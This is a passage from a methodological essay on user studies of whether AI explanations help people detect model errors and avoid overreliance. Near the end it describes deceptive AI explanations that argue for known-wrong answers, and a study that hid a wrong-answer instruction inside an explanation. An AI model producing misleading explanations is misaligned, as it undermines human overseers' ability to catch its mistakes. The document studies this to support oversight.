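In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong compared six ways of presenting a language model's reasoning in September 2026. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write six versions of the reasoning for each of 27 problems, and kept only problems where every version reached the right answer. They then planted one error in some of the texts. The final sample was 50 people, recruited in university classes.

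In the table, a false alarm means reporting an error in a correct text. The reliance rating is how much people said they would rely on the reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Located the planted error | Reliance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Step-by-step, most common of several answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
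| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Decomposition into smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but check better with plain step-by-step text. The claim about checking has more support than the claim about preference. Plans got 13 votes, while decompositions and plain text got 11 each, so the preference for structure over plain text rests on a difference of two votes. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. Rates of 19.2% and 7.7% would match 5 and 2 false alarms in 26 judgements.

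The gap in locating errors, 95.5% for plain text against 57.1% for plans, is too large to dismiss in this way. Decompositions did nearly as well as plain text, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, for one type of problem, the researchers planted errors only in decompositions and templates. Participants also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could catch an error by noticing that two versions disagreed. A supervisor reading a single answer can't do that.

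Some ratings matched performance. Plain step-by-step text got the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding, and people also checked it best. When choosing the best format for spotting errors, 16 people picked plain text and 9 picked decompositions, but for "critical evaluation", 6 picked plain text and 16 picked decompositions. A study that asked only one of these questions could have recommended either format, depending on which one it asked. The meal experiments, which tested real decisions, are better evidence that people can prefer explanations that serve them worse.

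### The illusion of explanatory depth

Ratings of understanding can be too high because people overestimate what they know. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a 2002 study by Rozenblit and Keil, which found that people think they know how things like bicycles and zips work, but their confidence drops sharply when they have to explain them in detail. This overconfidence is called the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI in 2021. People who had seen explanations of individual outputs felt that they understood the system, but lowered their ratings after being tested on it.

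Asking people to explain the system exposes the illusion of understanding because recognising an explanation is much easier than producing one. Someone who has read that a loan system "considers income and debt" may feel well informed. They notice what they don't know when they try to write down how the system weighs the two and what would happen to an applicant with high income and high debt. A researcher can ask people to rate their understanding before and after they write the explanation. The drop in the rating measures their overconfidence, and comparing the explanation with the actual system shows how much they understood.

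The exercise should come after any decisions the researcher wants to measure. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) notes, citing education research, that explaining something is a way of learning it. Participants who have just done the exercise are therefore no longer typical users.

Good explanations can also lower people's ratings. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. The researchers think the explanations showed people how much there was to know, so they judged themselves more strictly the second time. They cite an earlier study in which people who got no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who got accurate explanations, so a comparison of ratings alone would have suggested that the explanations did harm.

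Experts can also place too much confidence in explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft two popular tools that chart which features a model relies on. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), the tools sometimes helped the professionals spot missing values in the data, but the professionals often misread the charts, and some couldn't say what the charts showed. They were still more willing to deploy the model, even when something seemed wrong to them. This also happened when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense.

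Kaur said that people would "justify oddities in the data by creating narratives that explained them". A survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion and confidence. Eleven participants are too few to establish how common the problem is, but a high rating from professionals doesn't establish that an explanation is sound. Asking participants to explain the charts revealed more than asking how confident they were.

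### When ratings are worth having

An explanation can't help people who refuse to use the tool, and ratings may predict who will use it. Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted people's intention to use AI. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), trust scores correlated at 0.44 with how often people said they used AI. Both results compare one self-report with another, and people who like AI may answer every question about it favourably. Records of actual use would be better evidence. Still, a hospital can reasonably ask its nurses what they think of a system before buying it, and low ratings can reveal an irritating display that an accuracy test would miss.

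People may also be owed an explanation even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. A person refused a loan, for example, has an interest in knowing why and in being treated as someone who deserves an answer. Researchers who want to know whether applicants feel respected have to ask them.

A loan applicant who gets an uninformative explanation may feel satisfied with it and still have nothing to put in an appeal. Iris Howley, a computer scientist at Williams College, told MIT Technology Review that people need the power to reject automated decisions. Researchers could measure how well people can contest decisions by giving them loan refusals based on a planted error, such as a wrong income figure, and counting how many of their appeals identify it.

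## Advice experiments with planted errors

Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes by running an advice experiment with planted errors. Participants make a series of decisions with help from an AI that the experimenters have set up to be wrong in some cases, and the experimenters count how often participants follow its advice.

### The standard design

Experimenters choose cases with known answers, set the AI's error rate, and randomly assign participants to see its answers with or without an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues used this design in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze. In the main version, the AI suggested the wrong exit for 6 of 30 mazes. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted.

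The AI in the maze experiments was a script, but experimenters can also train a real model and show people an unusually large share of its mistakes. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, trained a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies with 89% accuracy, then chose cases so that it was right in 73.7% of those shown to participants. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give a good reason to do this instead of training a worse model, whose errors and explanations would not resemble those of a system that anyone would use.

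### Counting who follows the AI

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of all decisions that match the AI's answer. To judge whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to split it:

- *H* is the share of right outputs that people follow. Underreliance is 1 − *H*.
- *F* is the share of wrong outputs that people follow, which is overreliance.

If the AI is right on a share *p* of the cases, the agreement rate is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

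If participants answer before they see the AI's advice, researchers can also calculate the switching rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer.

Researchers use "overreliance" for two measures, which makes studies hard to compare. Vasconcelos and colleagues count every decision that matches a wrong suggestion, while *Adjust for Trust* counts only cases where the person first gave a different answer. Suppose 100 people see a wrong output, 30 would have made the same mistake alone, and 14 of the other 70 switch to the AI's answer. Overreliance is 44% by the first definition and 20% by the second. The first is better for estimating how many errors get past a supervisor, and the second for measuring how much the AI influenced people.

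*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) avoids ambiguity by naming each sequence of initial answer, advice and final answer. For example, "negative AI reliance" means that someone started with the right answer, got wrong advice and ended with the wrong answer.

### Discrimination and the willingness to follow

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates discrimination from a general willingness to follow the AI.

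The theory assumes that each output gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person follows every output whose impression is above some threshold. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the two rates are enough to calculate

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

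where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and a lower value means that the person follows more readily.

Suppose the AI answers yes-or-no questions, so anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. Suppose also that explanations raise *H* from 90% to 95% and *F* from 60% to 72%.

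| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right outputs (*H*) | 90% | 95% |
| Follows wrong outputs (*F*) | 60% | 72% |
| Discrimination (*d*′) | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.77 | −1.11 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 80% | 81.6% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 61.5% |

The explanations barely change participants' ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They mostly make people more willing to follow the AI, so, as in the used-car experiment, their effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and participants follow correct advice at rate *H* and incorrect advice at rate *F*, their accuracy is *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*). The explanations raise *H* by 5 percentage points and *F* by 12, so they change accuracy by 5*p* − 12(1 − *p*) points, which is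 positive only if *p* is above 12/17, or about 71%. One researcher could set the AI's accuracy at 80% and report that explanations improve decisions, and another could set it at 50% and report that they do harm, even though the participants behaved identically.

The experiments in this section set the AI's accuracy at very different levels, for defensible reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose 80% because people in their pilot studies solved 83.5% of the mazes alone, and they didn't want participants to rely on the AI just because it was better. Others chose 50% to get enough errors to study. Errors are often far rarer in deployed systems, and this also affects how vigilant people are. Researchers should therefore report *H* and *F* separately and calculate accuracy for the error rate they expect in practice, although people might behave differently at that rate.

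The best criterion depends on the stakes too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula. A person should reject an output if their evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right output / cost of following a wrong one)

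and each cost includes the benefit that the person misses. If the AI is right 80% of the time and both mistakes cost the same, β is 4, so people should reject only on strong evidence. If following a wrong output costs ten times as much, β is 0.4, and they should reject even some outputs that look slightly more right than wrong.

In the example, the gap between *H* and *F* shrinks from 30 points to 23, but *d*′ rises slightly because it gives a rise from 90% to 95% more weight than one from 60% to 65%. This weighting is reasonable only if the bell-curve assumption roughly holds.

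*z* is infinite for 0% and 100%, which are common when each person sees only a few errors. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of outputs followed and 1 to the number shown. Someone who follows none of three wrong outputs then gets an *F* of 0.5/4, or 12.5%. With so few errors, the correction strongly affects the score, so every group needs the same number of cases.

### Arguments on both sides

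The AI's error rate matters a great deal in the experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026). High school graduates each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were right, and participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

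Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments on both sides. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the others follow from them.

| Display | Accepted right answers (*H*) | Accepted wrong answers (*F*) | *d*′ | Accuracy if AI right 50% | Accuracy if AI right 90% |
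|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 53% | 59% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 58% | 71% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 60% | 66% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 58% | 64% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 60% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the full chain of thought did about as well on *d*′ and accuracy as those who read the two-sided arguments. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the chain-of-thought readers would have been six points more accurate.

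People shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters when missing an error has serious consequences. But each rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point difference from the answer-only group could easily be due to chance.

The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it also depends on the AI's error rate. False trust was 40.9% for two-sided arguments, but the same behaviour would give about 7% with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

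In the paper's example, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer mostly lists mistakes someone could have made, such as mishandling a substitution, but doesn't identify any in the solution. Arguments like this could make people more sceptical of everything without helping them find errors.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to explain why many studies had found that explanations don't reduce overreliance on AI. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 people.

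In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. When the AI was wrong, its highlighted route went through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on the others. The estimated reductions were 0.16 for small mazes, 0.92 for medium and 1.74 for large. These are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentages, and only the 95% interval for large mazes (0.89 to 2.76) excluded zero.

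The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). These contained the same information but were harder to check, and people who got them relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people with no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each got about three wrong suggestions. The software had to detect the illegal move to colour the route, so it could have rejected the suggestion without a person checking it.

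The fourth study raised the bonus for a correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50, which also reduced overreliance. In the fifth, participants gave up more of their possible pay to get highlighted routes than to get written ones.

Highlighting probably helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because overreliance fell and accuracy on the largest mazes rose. If people had just rejected more suggestions of every kind, overreliance would also have fallen, but accuracy would almost certainly have dropped, since four in five suggestions were right.

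This is good evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors when it makes the answer easy to check. It is weaker evidence about typical explanations. A route through a maze proves that an exit is right, and anyone can check the route by looking for walls across it. A heat map on an X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's diagnosis but doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

### Easy and hard decisions

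Zhang and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. Their 200 participants read biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon and physician. All of them saw the AI's guess, and about half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced it.

The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

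Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. If everyone agrees, the difficulty is 0. If people choose at random among the five professions, *a* is 0.2 and the difficulty is 1.

Each participant saw 14 correct AI guesses and 5 wrong ones drawn from a set of 14 planted errors. The table shows how often a typical participant chose the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

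| Decision | No AI | AI without highlights | AI with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The highlights seemed to help with easy decisions but not hard ones. The change in their effect as difficulty increased was statistically significant (*p* = 0.039), but the two AI groups did not differ significantly at any single difficulty level. The more reliable result is that seeing a wrong guess made people choose it more often at every level, with or without highlights.

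A baseline matters because, as the "no AI" column shows, about half the participants chose the AI's wrong answer on hard decisions without having seen it. Counting all 74% or 77% as overreliance would greatly overstate the AI's influence. Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid such agreement by choosing biographies on which most of 12 volunteers disagreed with the AI, but the volunteers' answers predicted the participants' answers poorly.

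Some of the "errors" are also debatable. One biography describes a woman with a doctorate in organizational behaviour who had been a Harvard professor for ten years. The dataset labels her a psychologist, so participants who followed the AI's guess of "professor" counted as overreliant.

The study also can't show whether the highlights helped people tell right guesses from wrong ones, because Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse the right guesses. They included them only to give the AI a believable accuracy. If people with highlights also rejected more right guesses on easy biographies, they had just become more sceptical.

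The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more work, but it has one clear solution, and a highlighted route saves most of the work of checking. A hard biography is ambiguous, so more effort won't settle whether the person is a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting "patients" doesn't help anyone who is unsure which profession the word suggests. Many difficult medical decisions are probably more like the biographies, so the maze experiments don't justify concluding that explanations help most where decisions are hardest.

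### Answering before seeing the AI

Asking people for their own answer first lets researchers calculate the switching rate, but it also changes how people behave. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested an answer-first procedure as one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, people also followed correct advice less often, so part of the reduction probably came from a stricter criterion for accepting any advice.

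In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used the answer-first procedure with their student dropout task. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% where it was wrong, a *d*′ of only 0.36. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73% they would have scored by always following the AI.

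Text and bar chart explanations were associated with far more switching than no explanation. Among people with no experience of AI, text seemed to persuade them without helping them tell right advice from wrong. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. However, the researchers tested text and bar charts in a second round with a different AI, so the format of the explanation may not be the only cause of the difference in switching.

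The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. It appeared on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

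Skipping the explanation when the AI agrees makes sense for someone who wants to finish quickly, but it weakens oversight. If the person and the AI make the same mistake, the person has little reason to read the explanation that might reveal it. The switching rate doesn't capture this problem because it covers only cases where the two disagree.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They found that people usually stick to their first answers. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

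They compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% where it was wrong. That gives a *d*′ of about 0.48, compared with 0.43 for people who got the advice directly, so the two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The procedure still raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, mainly because it accepted more of the AI's answers and the AI was right 77% of the time. With a much less accurate AI, it could easily have done worse.

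Researchers can get a baseline in two ways without asking for an answer just before the advice. Chen and colleagues had participants do all the cases alone and then do them again, in random order, with the AI. This shows how each person's decisions changed, but people may remember their earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues had each participant do some cases alone and others with the AI, and varied which cases came with the AI. Nobody sees a case twice in this design, but researchers learn only how the average answer changed, not who switched.

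Whether an experiment asks participants to answer before they see the AI's answer should depend on how the system under study will be used. If a hospital will require doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, the experiment should too. If doctors will see the AI's answer first, asking for theirs beforehand will probably make them look less reliant on the AI than they will be at work.

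### Pay, feedback and early errors

Many online participants earn a flat fee, so they have little reason to check the AI's advice. Paying for accuracy gives them a reason, and the maze experiment suggests that the amount matters. But equal pay for every correct decision doesn't reproduce a supervisor's incentives. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a participant who accepts all its advice earns 80% of the maximum bonus. An experiment about oversight should pay more for catching an error, in proportion to the harm that missing it would cause.

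Feedback teaches people how good the AI is. During training, Vasconcelos and colleagues told participants whether their answers were right, because people in the pilot studies had behaved erratically until they got used to the AI. They withheld feedback during the test so that opinions of the AI wouldn't keep changing. Zhang and colleagues gave no feedback. Giving or withholding feedback can be realistic, depending on the task. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, while a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

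When people do see errors, those errors can affect their decisions on unrelated cases. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two imaginary crops needed, or delegated the prediction to an AI. They had a helpful rule for one crop but not for the other. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people also delegated less on the easier one, although its predictions for that crop were as good as possible. Errors on the easier crop could increase delegation on the harder one. So people may respond differently to the same cases if one study plants obvious errors and another plants subtle ones.

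Erlei and colleagues also cite evidence that people react more strongly to errors they see early. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) accounted for this by making the AI's first two recommendations correct while keeping its overall accuracy at 70%. This prevents an unlucky start but makes the AI less accurate afterwards. In a session of 20 cases, for example, it would be right on 12 of the remaining 18, or 67%. The design also can't show how people react when a new system fails on its first day.

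Randomising the positions of the errors for each participant is usually better than using the same positions for everyone. Researchers can then compare people who met an error in the first few cases with people who didn't, looking only at later cases. If the two groups differ, the effect of an explanation may depend on whether a participant happened to meet an error early, and the researchers should check that the effect appears in both groups.

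### When people can say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require participants to give an answer, whereas a supervisor can often ask a colleague, order another test or leave a case undecided. AI advice may discourage people from using these options. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

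Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first four experiments, people with access to the AI could ask for its answer, and in the last one the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned some people to gain $0.10 for each right answer and lose $0.10 for each wrong one, with nothing gained or lost for declining.

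The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No pay for accuracy: without AI → with AI | Pay for accuracy: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% → 6% | |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% → 3% | |
| 2 (812 people) | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 (843 people) | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 (853 people) | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Yet in the second experiment, people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. Some people with AI must have abandoned right answers they would otherwise have given.

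Pay helped only a little. It made people ask the AI for advice less often and raised their share of right answers in the last experiment from 7% to 14%. At that rate, they still lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, although they could have lost nothing by declining every time.

The large, repeated effect is convincing for this kind of question. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, it's less clear what would happen with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, answering more questions would often be sensible. The experiments also didn't vary whether the AI explained its answers, so they can't show whether explanations reduce or worsen the problem.

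In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer much less often than in the first. The researchers suspect that asking for a confidence rating after every question encouraged guessing. When they dropped the ratings in the third experiment, people declined more often again.

An experiment on explanations could easily add a third option besides accepting or rejecting an output, such as referring it to a colleague. Suppose that without explanations, people accept 60 of 100 wrong outputs, reject 30 and refer 10. With explanations, they accept 40, reject 30 and refer 30. They accept 20 fewer errors with explanations, although they reject no more. If the experiment had forced them to accept or reject every output, many might have accepted the ones they doubted, and the benefit would have looked smaller or disappeared.

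Researchers should report referrals separately for right and wrong outputs, since someone who refers everything catches every error but saves no work. They also have to choose the payoff for a referral. If a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *l* and a referral earns nothing, answering has a positive expected payoff only when the chance of being right is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). When the gain and loss are equal, as in the film experiments, that threshold is 50%. Tripling the loss raises it to 75%, which is closer to how cautious a supervisor should be when mistakes are serious.

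## Planting flaws in the explanation itself

The planted errors in advice experiments are wrong answers, which people can often reject without reading the explanation. To test whether people check the reasoning, researchers can keep the answer correct and plant a flaw in the reasoning. People can then find the flaw only by reading the explanation or by guessing luckily.

Suppose an AI screens tenants for a £900-a-month flat, and rent may be at most 30% of a tenant's income. It approves four applicants and shows its calculation for each.

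| | Right to approve | Wrong to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Income is £3,200, and 30% of that is £960 | Same calculation, but the file is out of date and the applicant now earns £2,500 |
| Flawed reasoning | Income is £3,200, and the AI gives 30% of it as £1,060 | Income is £2,500, and the AI gives 30% of it as £950 |

If an AI's explanation contains an arithmetic error but the rental applicant can afford the rent, a supervisor should approve the applicant and report the error. A study that only lets participants accept or reject the output can't record both judgments, so researchers have to ask about the answer and the reasoning separately.

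Reasoning for a wrong answer can be sound only if "sound" means something weaker than having true premises and valid steps, which together guarantee a true conclusion. In this case, it means that the calculation fits the file. Studies differ in how they define the term.

### Omissions, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested all four combinations. They took 400 moral scenarios from a published dataset, each with a picture, a short description and a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". For each scenario they prepared one verdict that matched the label and one that didn't, with step-by-step reasoning written by an AI model. They left some of the reasoning clean and planted one of three flaws in the rest:

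- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on.
- For a contradiction, they reversed such a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Two people checked 120 of the edited texts and found the intended flaw in 95.8% of them. Readers needed no specialist knowledge to find the flaws. They could spot a contradiction by reading the text, and a hallucination by comparing the text with the picture and description. An omission is harder to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

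Eight hundred online workers in the United States each read one text. They said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error: right verdict | Reported an error: wrong verdict | Trust: right verdict | Trust: wrong verdict |
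|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the verdict was right, about half the readers caught the contradictions and hallucinations, and fewer than a third caught the omissions. People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in reasoning with no planted flaws. Reasoning with a planted contradiction drew more error reports than unflawed reasoning, by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and 55 when it was wrong. So a wrong verdict seems mainly to have made people more willing to report an error. Some of the 27% who reported errors in unflawed reasoning with a wrong verdict may also have been right, since reasoning that reaches the wrong moral verdict has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if it has none of the three planted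 flaws.

In the study by Park and colleagues, the verdict affected trust more than flaws in the reasoning did, but planted flaws still lowered trust by 0.7 to 1.4 points when the verdict was right. The word "regardless" is therefore too strong in their conclusion that people often base their trust on whether they agree with the verdict, regardless of flaws in the reasoning.

The low detection rate for omissions may partly come from the question. A missing step isn't obviously "a factual or logical error", and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. When the researchers put a similar question to an AI model, it caught 31% of omissions. When they also gave it definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79%, without raising more false alarms on clean reasoning. Definitions might help people too, which is worth testing because omissions were also the most common flaw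 in reasoning the researchers collected from six AI models.

Asking about errors first probably made people look harder than they normally would. Researchers could check this by asking half the participants only about agreement and trust.

The researchers also randomly varied the tone of the texts by changing a few words, such as "might" to "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts and 40.5% of confident ones, but their trust hardly changed. These rates appear to include texts without planted flaws, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

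### Who notices a flaw

Among people who read flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who read clean reasoning. Park and colleagues describe this split as "measured, not assigned". They didn't randomly assign people to notice the flaw, so noticing it may not be what lowered trust by more than a point. People who already distrust AI may look harder for mistakes.

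The verdict also explains part of the gap, because people who saw a wrong verdict both reported more errors and trusted the system less. Even if noticing had made no difference to trust among people who saw the same kind of flaw and verdict, those who noticed would have averaged 2.24 and the others 2.77, assuming equally many people saw each combination. That difference is nearly half of the observed gap, and the data can't show how much of the rest comes from noticing.

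Random assignment protects the comparison between everyone who got flawed reasoning and everyone who got clean reasoning, whether or not they noticed anything. Average trust was about 2.5 with flawed reasoning and 3.2 with clean reasoning. Sceptical people should be about equally common in both groups, so scepticism is unlikely to explain the difference. But each scenario came with only one kind of reasoning, so the two groups judged different scenarios, and some scenarios may produce more trust than others. Preparing all four versions of every scenario would fix this.

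To study how noticing a flaw affects trust, researchers could highlight the flawed sentence for a random half of the readers and a sound sentence for the rest. If the first group trusts the system less, pointing out the flaw probably caused the difference.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used naturally occurring flaws. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. They randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

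| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they followed wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Adding an explanation made people follow both kinds of answer more often. Adding only sources made them follow right answers more and wrong answers less, which is the pattern a supervisor needs. The sources were real and mostly accurate. Broken or irrelevant links would presumably help less.

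Most of the explanations for wrong answers had no internal contradiction, so readers generally needed to know the subject or open a link to catch the mistake. When links were available, people opened them only about a quarter of the time. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. But people chose whether to open links, so this comparison isn't randomised, unlike the one between displays.

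Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Anyone could spot this with simple arithmetic. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

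The contradictions probably helped people reject wrong answers, but they occurred in only three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less tempting anyway. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations. Researchers could test this by writing a consistent and a contradictory explanation for every answer, right or wrong.

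### Wrong explanations for birds

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people, most with some interest in nature, to identify 12 birds from photographs. Participants answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong AI answer and correct or incorrect explanation.

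Some participants got written descriptions, which the researchers called incorrect if they didn't fit the species the AI had named. Others got three photographs of supposedly similar birds, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the one named. So when the AI named the wrong species, an explanation counted as "correct" if it fitted that wrong species.

Correct explanations could mislead experts when the explanations were photographs. Experts who started with the right answer and then got a wrong one from the AI kept their own answer 57% of the time if the explanation was incorrect, but only 29% if it was correct. Three matching pictures of the wrong species may have made the AI's answer more convincing. Written descriptions did not have this effect.

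People generally needed to know what the named species looks like to catch a false description. If the AI had named the right bird, though, they could compare the description with the photograph. Mismatched photographs were easier to notice without that knowledge, at least when the birds looked very different.

The size of the effect on experts is uncertain because the researchers picked correct and incorrect explanations from the AI's existing output. The two kinds were often about different birds, some of which may have been harder to identify. Pairing each bird and AI answer with both a correct and an incorrect explanation would remove this problem.

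### Deceptive explanations

A deceptive explanation argues for an answer that the experimenters know is wrong. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate from 1 to 5 how likely 20 statements were to be true. The statements were news headlines for some participants and trivia for others. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. A randomly chosen half saw only "true" or "false", and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older language model.

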